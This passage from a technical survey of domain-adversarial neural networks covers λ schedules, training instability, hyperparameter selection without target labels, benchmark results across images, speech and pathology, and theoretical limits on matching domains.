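The choice of loss matters more in some experiments than in others. Ganin and Lempitsky tried flipped labels and saw no significant improvement over the reversal layer. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (Klein and Nabi, 2025) collects earlier results comparing likelihood-based training, in which the encoder raises the adversary's loss, with maximum entropy. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, the adversary's accuracy was 80% with the likelihood-based loss and 16% with maximum entropy, where chance for the hidden variable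 is 1%. Accuracy on the wanted task was 74% with the likelihood-based loss and 71% with maximum entropy. But the adversary's accuracy was the same with either loss on a set of German credit records (80%) and on the YaleB face photographs (57%).

When the hidden variable has many values, such as a person's identity, an even split may be the wrong target, because an adversary can easily rule out most people but not those who look like the right one. Klein and Nabi's *focal entropy* therefore puts most of the target probability on the values most similar to the true one. With 100 classes and five similar ones, each similar class gets 19% and each of the others about 0.05%. On CIFAR-100, the adversary's accuracy was 16%, the same as with ordinary maximum entropy, but accuracy on the task rose to 82%. The method also splits the representation in two and discards the half that collects the private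 information, so the gain may not come from the new entropy alone.

### Increasing λ during training

At the start of training the adversary's weights are random, and its gradient says little about how to hide the domain. Ganin and Lempitsky therefore start λ at 0 and raise it towards 1:

λ = 2/(1 + exp(−10p)) − 1

Here p is the fraction of training completed.

| Training completed (p) | 0 | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 100% |
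|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 0 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Most of the increase in λ comes in the first third of training. The number 10 sets the steepness, and Ganin and Lempitsky did not tune it. The learning rate also follows a schedule, falling from 0.01 to about 0.0017, so the encoder's adversarial steps become smaller late in training even though λ stays near 1.

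The schedule applies only to the encoder. Ganin and colleagues kept the adversary's weight at 1 so that it would learn as fast as the task predictor. An engineer who multiplied the adversary's loss by the rising λ, as in the later article's formula, would also slow the adversary down early in training, when it most needs to learn. To correct this, the engineer would have to divide the adversary's learning rate by λ.

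The formula is still in use. *Contrast-Informed Augmentation and Domain-Adversarial Training for Adult-to-Neonatal MR Reconstruction Generalization* (2026) applies it unchanged in a network that reconstructs magnetic resonance images. *Investigation of generalization to unseen audio generation models* (2026) uses the same schedule to hide which program generated a sound clip. Klein and Nabi use a simpler version with two phases: they first train the encoder without the adversary, then add the adversary.

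Starting with a small λ protects the encoder from an adversary whose predictions are still close to chance, but it does not prevent saturation and may even encourage it. While λ is small, the encoder does little to stop the adversary from learning to separate the domains. By the time λ rises, the gradient it multiplies may already be close to zero.

### Instability

Knobbout describes the signal from the adversary as paradoxical because a competent adversary gives the encoder a useful direction but a weak gradient, while an incompetent one gives a strong gradient in an uninformative direction. His remedy, *dampening*, multiplies the signal by the adversary's gain in accuracy over always giving the most common answer, divided by the largest possible gain. With two groups of equal size, the factor is 0.6 when the adversary is right 80% of the time and 0 when it is right 50% of the time. Dampening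 therefore shrinks the updates from an adversary that is guessing, but it cannot strengthen the weak gradient of a competent one, since the factor never exceeds 1.

Single examples can cause trouble in the same way. Under the reversed loss, an input that the adversary gets badly wrong sends the encoder a much larger gradient than one it gets right (1.762 against 0.238 in the table above). In *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS*, Jung and Kim (2020) trained a speech synthesizer whose representation of a text should not depend on who reads it aloud. Earlier work had found that such outliers made training unstable, so they clipped gradients larger than 0.1. Six listeners rated the resulting speech as more natural and closer to the intended voice than speech from a system without the adversary. Jung and Kim did not test the adversary without clipping, so their experiment does not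 show how much the clipping contributed.

Clipping limits step size but does not stop the weights from circling. Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adversarial Training*, analyse this circling by treating the encoder, task predictor and adversary as three players in a game. They look for a Nash equilibrium, where no player can lower its own loss by changing only its own weights. Near such a point, the updates both pull the weights towards it and rotate them around it. If the pull has strength a and the rotation a larger strength b, gradient descent with a reversal layer converges only if the learning rate is below 2a/(b² − a²).

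In Acuna and colleagues' example, a is 3 and b is about 99, so the learning rate must stay below about 0.0006. The paper prints 0.0062, but at that rate each step would take the rotating weights about 16% further from the equilibrium. Ordinary training has no rotation, so this limit does not arise. The two-input example above has rotation but no pull, so no learning rate is small enough.

Acuna and colleagues propose following the curve more closely. The simplest version takes a trial step, computes the gradient there too, and then uses the average of the two gradients for the real step. They tested it on VisDA, where a classifier trained on rendered 3D models must recognise objects in photographs. Accuracy on the photographs rose from 71.7% to 73.8% with the original domain-adversarial method. With a newer method it rose from 72.9% to 76.4%, after 10,500 training steps instead of 29,500.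 Each step took less than twice as long as an ordinary one, so total training time fell. The proof assumes that training starts near an equilibrium, which they say is hard to check and may not hold in practice.

They also compared standard optimizers on handwritten digits. Plain gradient descent was the most stable. Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, was the least stable and diverged at learning rates above 0.001. Adam is still common in adversarial training, and the tissue-graph model uses it for both the encoder and the adversary.

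There is also little theory to guide how strong the adversary should be. Ganin and colleagues mostly used two hidden layers of 1,024 units, but used a single layer of 100 units for MNIST to save time. They call these choices arbitrary and say tuning might improve the results. A larger adversary, or several at once, can detect more of what z reveals, but a larger one also takes longer to train and can saturate more completely.

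Recent results show that instability remains a practical problem. In *Discriminator-free adversarial domain adaptation for robust speech classification*, Kaloga and Kodrasi (2026) compared a domain-adversarial network with the same network without adaptation. They also tested DALN, which uses the task predictor in place of a separate adversary. DALN compares how confident and varied the predictor's outputs are in the two domains. The figures are average changes in target accuracy, in percentage points (for emotions, accuracy averaged over the classes).

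| Task | Domain-adversarial network | DALN |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, between English datasets | −0.1 | +7.3 |
| Emotion, between languages | −8.2 | +5.0 |
| Emotion, added noise | −1.2 | +4.0 |
| Parkinson's disease, added noise | +10.2 | +14.6 |

The domain-adversarial network did better than no adaptation in only two of the twelve language pairs, and in the worst pair it lost 25.6 points. Kaloga and Kodrasi name the adversary's relative capacity and the λ schedule as likely causes of such losses. DALN still contains a gradient reversal layer, so the results are evidence against training a separate adversary on these small datasets, not against reversing gradients.

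Some other adversarial games are more stable. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) lists exploding gradients, oscillation and unstable plateaus as the usual signs of unstable training. It reports training a different kind of adversary, which adjusts a set of weights, 20 times at each of three learning rates on the SVHN-to-MNIST task. The gradients shrank smoothly in every setting. Shrinking gradients would not be enough to show that a domain-adversarial network is training well, because the encoder's adversarial gradient also shrinks when a confident adversary saturates.

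### Choosing λ without target labels

Without target labels, an engineer cannot try several values of λ and keep the one with the lowest target error. The source error does not show whether hiding the domain has helped on the target. Ganin and Lempitsky suggest watching both the task predictor's error on held-out source data and the adversary's error. In their experiments, adaptation tended to succeed when the source error was low and the adversary's error was high. But the adversary's error can also be high because the adversary was badly trained, and without target labels, neither error directly measures performance on the target.

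Ganin and colleagues later used **reverse validation**, which they adapted from earlier work by Zhong and colleagues. For each candidate value of λ it works as follows:

1. Set aside 10% of the source data and 10% of the target data.
2. Train the network on the remaining labelled source data and unlabelled target data.
3. Use this network to label the target data.
4. Train a second network in the opposite direction, with the target data and their predicted labels as the source, and the original source data without labels as the target.
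5. Measure the second network's error on the source data set aside in step 1, whose true labels are known.

The engineer keeps the λ that gives the lowest error in step 5. If the first network labels the target data badly, the second learns from bad labels and should do badly when tested on the source data.

For the Amazon reviews, Ganin and colleagues tried nine values of λ between 0.01 and 1 and two representation sizes, which meant training 36 networks for each pair of product types. They most often selected a λ of about 0.31. This search would have taken too much computation for the larger image networks, so they used the fixed schedule for those.

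Reverse validation can miss an error if the second network undoes it. Suppose the first network matches the scanned 3s with the photographed 8s, and the scanned 8s with the photographed 3s. It will then label every photographed 8 as a 3 and every photographed 3 as an 8. If the second network makes the same match in reverse, it will label the scanned 3s and 8s correctly, and the error in step 5 will be low despite the first network's mistakes. Ganin and colleagues obtained better accuracy when they started the second network from the weights of the first, but this may make such a repeated mismatch more likely.

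Published results are not always comparable, because researchers choose their settings in different ways. For the digit experiments, Acuna and colleagues chose theirs by accuracy on the target domain. They describe this practice as usual in the field, but it requires target labels. Kaloga and Kodrasi never used target labels and tuned the steepness of the λ schedule on held-out source data, so the poor results of their domain-adversarial network may partly reflect a badly chosen schedule.

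When the aim is to hide a sensitive attribute, the labels needed to choose λ are usually available. Raff and Sylvester report that their results hardly changed for any λ between 50 and 2,000. On the Adult census data, the version trained to predict income had an accuracy of 75.4%, no measurable difference between the groups, and a perfect score for giving similar people the same answer. But about three quarters of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, so a classifier that predicted a low income for everyone would get much the same scores. The results may therefore have been insensitive to λ only because every large value also removed the useful information. Raff and Sylvester also favoured this outcome by choosing the training epoch with the smallest difference between groups and using accuracy only to break ties.

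Knobbout argues that λ is the wrong thing to choose, because nobody can say in advance how much censoring a given value will produce or explain the choice to the people affected. He proposes limiting what a competent adversary may achieve, for example to 60% accuracy in predicting gender from a loan application, and keeping as much other information as possible within that limit.

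## Adapting to a new domain: methods and results

Ganin and colleagues tested their domain-adversarial network (DANN) on problems ranging from a few hundred points in a plane to half a million synthetic images. It helped a great deal on some, hardly at all on others, and failed on one.

### Points and product reviews

In the smallest problem, the source domain is two interlocking crescents of 150 points each, one crescent per class. The target domain is 300 unlabelled points drawn the same way and rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network with 15 hidden units separated the source crescents but misclassified some of the rotated points. DANN, with the same architecture, classified every point in both domains correctly.

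Ganin and colleagues also trained a domain classifier on the ordinary network's hidden layer, without letting its gradient reach the encoder. This classifier roughly recovered the angle of rotation, but DANN's adversary could not. Each hidden unit corresponds to a straight line across the plane. In the ordinary network, most of these lines helped to separate the classes but also revealed the rotation. The most common of these lines were absent in DANN.

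The Amazon reviews cover books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, which gives twelve ways to train on one product type and test on another. The task was to distinguish reviews with four or five stars from those with three or fewer. Every method received 2,000 labelled source reviews, and DANN also received 2,000 unlabelled target reviews. DANN beat an ordinary network on nine of the twelve tasks, tied on one and lost on two, but average accuracy rose only from 76.1% to 76.3%. The largest gain was 2.2 percentage points (DVDs to electronics) and the largest loss was 1.4 points (books to electronics). The other differences were at most 0.6 points, which is about the standard error of an accuracy measured on 3,000 to 6,000 reviews. According to a statistical test, the probability that DANN was the better method was 0.87.

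DANN therefore gained little accuracy from reducing the proxy A-distance between product types. Better input features helped far more. With features from the older method that reconstructs corrupted reviews, the ordinary network averaged 80.3% and DANN 81.3%.

### Digits, signs and objects

The gains on images were much larger. For one task, Ganin and colleagues created the MNIST-M dataset by blending MNIST digits into patches of colour photographs. For another, they generated about 500,000 images of numbers from Windows fonts, varying the position, colour and blur, as a substitute for labelled house numbers. They did the same for traffic signs, with 100,000 synthetic images of 43 kinds of sign.

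| Source → target | Source only | DANN | Trained on target labels | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 52.25% | 76.66% | 95.96% | 55.8% |
| Synthetic digits → SVHN | 86.74% | 91.09% | 92.20% | 79.7% |
| SVHN → MNIST | 54.90% | 73.85% | 99.42% | 42.6% |
| Synthetic signs → real signs | 79.00% | 88.65% | 99.80% | 46.4% |

The last column shows DANN's accuracy gain as a share of the gap between a network trained only on the source and one trained on target labels. The paper reports 52.9% for MNIST-M, but the accuracies it lists work out to 55.8%. The share can mislead when the gap is small. DANN closed four fifths of the gap for the synthetic digits but gained only about 4 points, compared with 24 on MNIST-M.

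DANN failed to adapt from MNIST to SVHN, with accuracy of about 25%, no better than without adaptation. Ganin and colleagues suggest that the source data explain this. A network trained on SVHN's varied street photographs gives the two domains overlapping representations even before adaptation, whereas a network trained on MNIST's plain scans separates them strongly, which also makes saturation likely.

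The experiments on a small dataset of office objects started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. DANN raised accuracy from 64.2% to 73.0% when the source was Amazon product photographs and the target was webcam pictures. Between webcam pictures and those from a better camera, where the unadapted network already scored at least 96%, the gains were 0.3 and 1.4 points in the two directions. DANN also improved the matching of pedestrians across cameras for all eight pairs of datasets tested, although some improvements were slight.

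### Separate encoders for source and target

DANN passes images from both domains through one encoder. Tzeng and colleagues argue that this can make training difficult, because the same weights must handle two kinds of image. Their method, adversarial discriminative domain adaptation (ADDA), uses two encoders and trains them in stages:

1. Train an encoder and a task predictor on the labelled source images, then freeze both.
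2. Copy the encoder. Train the copy on target images so that an adversary cannot tell its representations from those of the frozen source encoder.
3. Classify target images with the copy and the original task predictor.

Because the source representation stays fixed, ADDA can use the flipped-label loss without the oscillation described earlier. Unlike DANN, it has no task loss during adversarial training, so there is no λ to choose, but there are also no labelled examples to keep the target 3s near the source 3s. Tzeng and colleagues warn that the target encoder can quickly learn a degenerate solution, so they initialize it with the source encoder's weights to reduce this risk.

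They tested ADDA on three digit tasks, including two with USPS, a set of handwritten digits from American mail. Choi, Rodriguez and Young (2024), in *An In-Depth Analysis of Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation for Digit Classification*, later rebuilt the method from its description and ran it on all six source-target pairs of the three datasets. The table gives target accuracy in per cent.

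| Source → target | Source only | Gradient reversal | ADDA | Source only, replication | ADDA, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → USPS | 75.2 | 77.1 | 89.4 | 43.1 | 68.9 |
| USPS → MNIST | 57.1 | 73.0 | 90.1 | 57.3 | 76.6 |
| SVHN → MNIST | 60.1 | 73.9 | 76.0 | 57.1 | 69.1 |
| SVHN → USPS | – | – | – | 59.7 | 60.6 |
| MNIST → SVHN | – | – | – | 23.7 | 32.9 |
| USPS → SVHN | – | – | – | 25.7 | 25.4 |

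ADDA clearly beat gradient reversal (DANN) when adapting between the two handwritten digit datasets. Its lead from SVHN to MNIST is less certain, because Tzeng and colleagues took DANN's 73.9% accuracy from the DANN article, where the unadapted network scored only 54.9%. DANN gained 19.0 points over the unadapted network in its own article, while ADDA gained 15.9 over the one in its own.

The replication found gains on five of the six pairs, but its accuracies were lower than the original ones. Choi and colleagues trained for the same number of epochs on every pair, which they say may not suit all of them. To save time, they first gave the adversary hidden layers of 100 units, but the results were poor, so they went back to the original 500. ADDA raised accuracy by 9 points on MNIST to SVHN, the pair where DANN had failed, but still misclassified two thirds of the house numbers.

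Choi and colleagues also tested the adapted target encoder on source images. After adaptation from SVHN to MNIST, its accuracy on SVHN was 36.6%, compared with 86.9% for the original encoder. Keeping both encoders avoids this loss, but an engineer must then know which domain each new image comes from.

In a harder test, Tzeng and colleagues trained a classifier on colour photographs of 19 types of household object and adapted it to images from a depth sensor. Adaptation raised accuracy from 13.9% to 21.1%, while a network trained on labelled depth images reached 46.8%. Accuracy rose from 2.9% to 44.7% for counters but fell for pillows and nightstands, and three classes that the unadapted network never recognised did not improve. Tzeng and colleagues describe the overall figures as averages over classes, but the 46.8% matches an average over images. If the other two figures are also averages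 over images, the adapted classifier was less accurate than always answering "chair", which would be correct for 611 of the 2,401 images, or 25.4%.

### Domains never seen in training

All these experiments are cases of **domain adaptation**, where unlabelled target inputs are available during training. In **domain generalization**, the engineer has labelled data from several source domains but no data from the target. For example, a hospital network might train a model on data from four sites and then use it at sites that have not opened yet. The engineer can still use DANN, with an adversary that predicts which source domain an input came from. But making the source domains indistinguishable from one another does not guarantee that a new domain will resemble them.

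Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared DANN and seven other methods with ordinary training, which minimizes the error on all source domains together. Their test suite, DomainBed, contains seven image datasets. One of them, PACS, shows the same kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. For each dataset, they held out one domain for testing, trained on the rest, and repeated this for every domain. They tried 20 random choices of settings for each method and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

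They chose among the 20 settings in three ways. The first used held-out images from the source domains. The second left out each source domain in turn and measured accuracy on it. The third used labelled images from the test domain, which they do not consider a valid way to compare methods. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on the unseen domains. Class-conditional DANN matches the domains separately within each class.

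| Settings chosen by accuracy on | Ordinary training | DANN | Class-conditional DANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out source images | 67.0 | 66.4 | 66.1 |
| Left-out source domains | 63.8 | 61.2 | 61.1 |
| Test-domain images | 68.9 | 68.2 | 68.7 |

Both adversarial methods did worse than ordinary training in all three comparisons, and no other method beat it by more than a point on average. When settings were chosen on held-out source images, DANN beat ordinary training by 1.3 points on VLCS, a set of photographs from four older collections, and by 1.2 on wildlife camera pictures. It fell short by 1.1 points on PACS, 2.1 on Office-Home and 2.8 on DomainNet. The last two are larger collections of everyday objects in several styles. Most of DANN's deficit in the second row comes from two datasets of digits, where its results also varied widely between repetitions.

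Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute the strength of ordinary training to a larger network, varied distortions of the training images and careful tuning. They say their result does not refute earlier work, since other methods might also improve with the same techniques. The result also does not test DANN on the problem it was designed for, because no target images were available.

Later experiments on two of these datasets gave similar results. In *Domain Generalization Guided by Large-Scale Pre-Trained Priors* (2024), DANN averaged 84.4% on PACS over three runs, against 86.2% for ordinary training, and 79.0% on VLCS, against 78.8%.

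In another re-test, *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) divides the DomainBed images into those that fit well with what a pretrained network has already learned and those that fit poorly. CLIPood, a way of fine-tuning a pretrained image network, scored 84.7% on the first group and 57.1% on the second. Even on the second group, methods designed for generalization beat ordinary training by up to 10%. The DomainBed finding that nothing clearly beats ordinary training therefore no longer holds for every method, but this evidence supports newer methods as a group, not adversarial training in particular.

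*SKADA-Bench* (2024) compares many adaptation methods on images, text, tables and biological signals, without using target labels to choose settings. Three common methods that adapt a deep network did significantly better than simpler ones on images but did poorly on biological signals. They also often needed more tuning.

### Vision-language models and prompts

CLIP, a network pretrained on images paired with text, can classify an image without further training by comparing it with a short text for each possible class. This is called zero-shot classification. *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that zero-shot CLIP with a ResNet-50 image network scores 71.8% on Office-Home. In DomainBed, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet reached 67.5% with ordinary training and 65.4% with DANN, even though both were trained on labelled Office-Home images.

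Zero-shot CLIP scores 82.4% with a stronger image network, a gain of 10.6 points. The best adaptation method that uses labelled source images adds a further 6.0 points, reaching 88.4%, and one that uses no source data reaches 86.2%. Adaptation therefore still helps, but less than changing the network did.

Engineers can also train only CLIP's text input. CoOp does this by replacing the words around the class name with vectors learned from labelled images. *Domain-Invariant Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (Khoee, Yu and Feldt, 2026) adds gradient reversal to CoOp. CLIP classifies each image by class name in one pass and, serving as the adversary, by domain name, such as "sketch" or "painting", in another. Training adjusts the vectors to improve the class predictions and worsen the domain predictions.

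Khoee and colleagues tested the method on Mini-DomainNet, which has 126 classes in four styles, training on three styles and testing on the fourth. CoOp averaged 82.3%. Using the same vectors for both passes raised this to 83.5%, and reserving half of them for each pass raised it to 84.5%, with gains on all four styles. On PACS, the version with shared vectors sometimes did no better than CoOp, or did worse. They did not test split vectors without gradient reversal, so part of the gain may come from the split.

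### Hospitals and scanners

Tissue images differ between hospitals because laboratories use different stains and scanners. Large networks pretrained on tissue images do not remove these differences. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten such networks and found that all strongly encode which medical centre an image came from. Biological features outweighed this information in only one network, and only slightly.

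Zhang (2025), in *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, added a small trainable layer and a gradient reversal layer to eleven frozen networks to try to hide which hospital an image came from. The study used 4,029 image patches of two types of breast cancer from four hospitals. For UNI, a widely used network, accuracy in predicting the hospital fell from 78% to 22%, about chance level for four hospitals, while accuracy in telling the two cancers apart stayed at 93%. Across all eleven networks, accuracy in telling the cancers apart changed by between −1 and +3 points, well within its variation between test folds.

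This is a null result for the task, but the experiment could not have shown much benefit. Zhang kept patches from the same slide together when dividing the data but did not hold out a hospital, so the classifiers were not tested on a new one. The method also did not always hide the hospital, which could still be predicted with 48% accuracy for the Phikon-v2 network. Zhang describes training separate hospital classifiers only on the original features, so a classifier newly trained on the adapted features might recover more information about the hospital.

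Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology*, tested on other hospitals but did not use an adversary. They fine-tuned two pretrained networks with a loss that directly penalizes differences between hospitals within each type of cancer. With unlabelled images from the target hospital, accuracy rose by 3.2 to 10.8 points, depending on the network and the cancer. When 70% of the target images showed one type of cancer and 30% the other, instead of half each, the gains fell to between 1.7 and 6.2 points.

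Vardi and colleagues also tested generalization on lung cancer, using four source hospitals and no images from the target. The gains from matching were only about 2 points, compared with 6.0 and 8.1 when target images were available. Training UNI on four hospitals instead of one had raised its accuracy from 78.8% to 81.6% before any matching, so collecting data from more hospitals helped at least as much as matching them. The gains from matching show that it can still benefit strong pretrained networks. Vardi and colleagues did not compare their loss with an adversary, so it is unclear whether adversarial training would have achieved the same.

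An adversary helped in a recent study of brain scans, but performance on the source domain got worse. *Contrast-Informed Augmentation and Domain-Adversarial Training for Adult-to-Neonatal MR Reconstruction Generalization* describes a network that reconstructs magnetic resonance images from incomplete measurements, which allows shorter scans. Raw scans of newborns are scarce, so the researchers trained the network on adult scans and on copies altered to resemble newborn scans, for example by swapping the brightness of white and grey matter. The adversary had to tell the original scans from the altered ones. The researchers used real newborn scans only in the final test.

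The researchers measured quality by structural similarity, where 1 means the image is identical to the complete scan, and by peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, which reflects the error per pixel. These are the results with a quarter of the usual measurements.

| Training | Newborns, similarity | Newborns, decibels | Adults, similarity | Adults, decibels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult scans only | 0.866 | 32.68 | 0.938 | 38.03 |
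| With altered copies | 0.895 | 33.49 | 0.940 | 38.37 |
| With altered copies and adversary | 0.924 | 33.98 | 0.937 | 35.29 |

The adversary improved both similarity and signal-to-noise ratio for newborns, but for adults it lowered the signal-to-noise ratio by 3.1 decibels, roughly doubling the squared error. A hospital that scans both groups might therefore prefer to keep two networks. With only an eighth of the measurements, the adversary again raised similarity for newborns, from 0.814 to 0.848, but slightly lowered the signal-to-noise ratio, from 29.56 to 29.43 decibels.

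### Speech without a separate adversary

In Kaloga and Kodrasi's speech experiments, DANN often made strong pretrained features less useful. They trained only a small network on top of features from large networks pretrained on unlabelled speech, using HuBERT for emotions and wav2vec 2.0 for Parkinson's disease. DALN, which uses the task predictor as the adversary, did better on average.

DALN arranges the task predictor's outputs for a batch in a matrix, with one row per recording and one column per class. It computes the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, which is large when the predictions are both confident and varied. For four recordings and two classes, the norm is 2.83 if the predictor is certain and assigns two recordings to each class. The norm is 2 if the predictor is certain but assigns all four to the same class, and 1.41 if it gives every recording a 50% chance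 of either class.

The discrepancy between the domains is the norm of the predictions for a source batch minus the norm for a target batch, divided by the batch size. The task predictor learns to increase this discrepancy while still classifying the source correctly, and the encoder learns to reduce it through a gradient reversal layer. This pushes the encoder towards target representations that produce confident and varied predictions. Those predictions can still be wrong, because swapping two classes in every prediction leaves the norm unchanged.

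Unlike DANN, DALN has no separate adversary and uses the class predictions. To separate the effects of these two differences, Kaloga and Kodrasi also tested CDAN, which has a separate adversary that uses the class predictions. The table adds CDAN to the earlier comparison of average changes in target accuracy, in percentage points.

| Task | DANN | CDAN | DALN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, between English datasets | −0.1 | +2.1 | +7.3 |
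| Emotion, between languages | −8.2 | −0.2 | +5.0 |
| Emotion, added noise | −1.2 | +2.0 | +4.0 |
| Parkinson's disease, added noise | +10.2 | +10.7 | +14.6 |

Between languages, DANN lowered accuracy on average. CDAN, which also uses the class predictions, removed almost all of that loss, but only DALN produced an average gain. DALN still lowered accuracy for four of the twelve language pairs. Its worst result was a loss of 7.9 points from English to Italian, where DANN lost only 1.8. From French to English, CDAN gained 22.3 points, twice as much as DALN.

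All three methods improved detection of Parkinson's disease in noisy recordings. The unadapted model classified 86.3% of speakers correctly in clean recordings but only 62.1% in noisy ones. Adaptation raised accuracy on noisy recordings to 72.3% with DANN and 76.7% with DALN.

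## Why matched domains can still give wrong predictions

Some of the losses in these experiments may come from unstable training, but an encoder can also fail when training goes as intended. The adversary compares all the source representations with all the target representations, without checking whether the photographed 3s are near the scanned 3s or the scanned 8s.

### Three kinds of shift

Researchers distinguish three kinds of difference between a source and a target domain.

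- **Covariate shift:** the distribution of inputs p(x) changes, but p(y|x), the probability of each label for a given input, stays the same. A hospital with older patients sees different scans, but the same scan means the same thing there.
- **Label shift:** the share of each label p(y) changes, but p(x|y), the distribution of inputs within each class, stays the same. A specialist cancer hospital receives more malignant tissue samples, but they look like malignant samples elsewhere.
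- **Conditional shift:** p(x|y) changes. A 3 in a street photograph looks different from a scanned 3.

Two domains can differ in several of these ways at once. Scans and street photographs show both covariate shift and conditional shift, because a picture of a 3 is a 3 in either domain. Zhao and colleagues also use "conditional shift" for a change in p(y|x).

Under covariate shift, one labelling rule is correct in both domains, which seems to favour adaptation. An encoder can destroy this advantage.

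### A perfect match that reverses the labels

In an example by Zhao and colleagues, each input is a single number. Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 have label 1. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 have label 1. A classifier that outputs 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no mistakes in either domain.

The encoder adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both domains are then uniform between 0 and 1, so no adversary can do better than chance. The last column of the table shows a second encoder, which also adds 1 to every source input but mirrors the target inputs (z = 2 − x).

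| Input x | Domain | Correct label | z, target shifted | z, target mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | Source | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| −0.2 | Source | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1.2 | Target | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1.8 | Target | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

With the shifted target, the correct label at each value of z is opposite in the two domains, so any classifier's prediction there is right in one domain and wrong in the other. Since z has the same distribution in both domains, every classifier's source and target errors sum to 1. A task predictor with zero source error therefore misclassifies every target input.

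In the Ben-David bound, the source error and the divergence are now both 0, but β, the combined error of the best single classifier, has increased from 0 to 1. The engineer cannot detect this increase without target labels.

The mirrored target also matches the source exactly, and a classifier that outputs 1 above 0.5 is then right in both domains. Both encoders have the same source loss and the same adversary loss, so the training objective does not favor the one that gives correct target predictions.

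*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives a similar example in which each input is two numbers between −1 and 1. The label is 1 when the second number is positive. The two numbers always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target. An encoder that keeps only one number, whichever it is, produces the same uniform distribution in both domains. A predictor can be right for every input in both domains if the encoder keeps the second number. If it keeps the first, the rule "predict 1 when the number is negative" is right for every source input and wrong for every target input.

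No other adaptation method can solve this example from the data alone. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves a general version of this result. The proof uses a region of inputs that occur only in the target, and two labelling rules that agree outside the region and disagree everywhere inside it. The training data are the same under both rules. Inside the region, any prediction that is right under one rule is wrong under the other, so under at least one rule the target error is at least half the region's share of the target data. An engineer therefore has to assume something about how the labels carry over from the source to the target.

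Simulations with less extreme data show the same weakness. *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (2023) compares several methods on data with six "label-flipping" features. A method that matched the overall distributions relied heavily on these features. A second method avoided them by also using features that stayed stable across several source domains, but this requires labelled data from more than one source.

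### Invertible encoders and overlapping domains

The encoder in the first example maps both −0.2 and 1.8 to 0.8, so no classifier can separate them afterwards, although their labels differ. Johansson and colleagues point out that covariate shift in the inputs generally carries over to the representation only if the encoder is invertible, meaning it never maps two inputs to the same z. But an invertible encoder cannot make separate domains overlap. To bring scans and photographs together, an encoder has to map some of them to the same z, and without target labels nobody can check that those inputs share a label.

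Johansson and colleagues replace the Ben-David bound with one that has three terms:

1. The source error, with more weight on representations that are more common in the target than in the source.
2. A penalty for target representations in regions where source data are scarce or absent.
3. The extra target error that comes from information the encoder has discarded.

An engineer can estimate the first two terms. The third is zero if the encoder is invertible, but otherwise it depends on target labels. Johansson and colleagues conjecture that it is smaller for nearly invertible encoders. If so, that would be a reason to also train the network to reconstruct its input from z.

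The second term measures **support overlap**, which is whether the source contains examples of everything that occurs in the target. If it does, and covariate shift holds, a classifier can learn the right answer for every target input from enough source data, even if the proportions differ. Suppose the source contains 3s and 8s, and the target contains only 3s that look like the source's 3s. A good source classifier already works on the target. But an adversary can still identify every 8 as coming from the source, so adversarial training pushes the encoder to make 8s look like 3s.

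Measures of distance between distributions can rank problems in the wrong order. In one example by Johansson and colleagues, a commonly used distance was smaller when part of the target lay outside the source than when the source covered the whole target. Their own measure of missing overlap was 0.33 in the first case and 0 in the second.

Image domains rarely overlap fully. No colour picture from MNIST-M occurs in MNIST, yet DANN improved accuracy on MNIST-M. Johansson and colleagues take such results to support the assumption that some invariant representation also predicts the labels well in both domains.

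### A limit set by the label rates

If the label rates differ between the source and the target, any classifier that uses an exactly invariant representation must make errors, no matter which encoder training produces. Suppose that half of the tissue samples in the source are malignant, but 90% of those in the target are. Because the representation has the same distribution in both domains, the classifier labels the same share of samples malignant in each, and that share must be wrong in at least one of them.

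1. A task predictor sees only z. If z has the same distribution in both domains, the predictor labels the same share r of samples malignant in both.
2. In each domain, r can differ from the true share only through mistakes, since false positives raise it and false negatives lower it. The error is therefore at least the difference between r and the true share.
3. The two errors sum to at least |r − 0.5| + |r − 0.9|, which is at least 0.4 for any r.

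When the domains are matched, the source and target errors sum to at least the gap between the label rates. A predictor that is perfect on the source labels half of the target samples as malignant when 90% are, so its target error is at least 0.4. A lower target error is possible, since labeling every sample as malignant would give an error of 0.1 on the target, but the source error would then be 0.5. Training does not lead to this solution because only the source has labels, so the task predictor is trained to reduce the source error.

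The limit remains even with more data, a larger network, or separate encoders for the two domains, as in ADDA. With more than two classes, the gap is the total variation distance between the label distributions, which is the largest difference between the domains in the share of examples that belong to any group of classes. The same limit applies when the two domains are two social groups.

Zhao and colleagues prove a related limit, their Theorem 4.3, which also covers partial matching:

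ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (√JS(y) − √JS(z))²

JS(y) is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the label distributions of the two domains, and JS(z) is the divergence between their representations. The theorem applies when JS(y) is at least as large as JS(z). Both are computed with base-2 logarithms, so they lie between 0 and 1.

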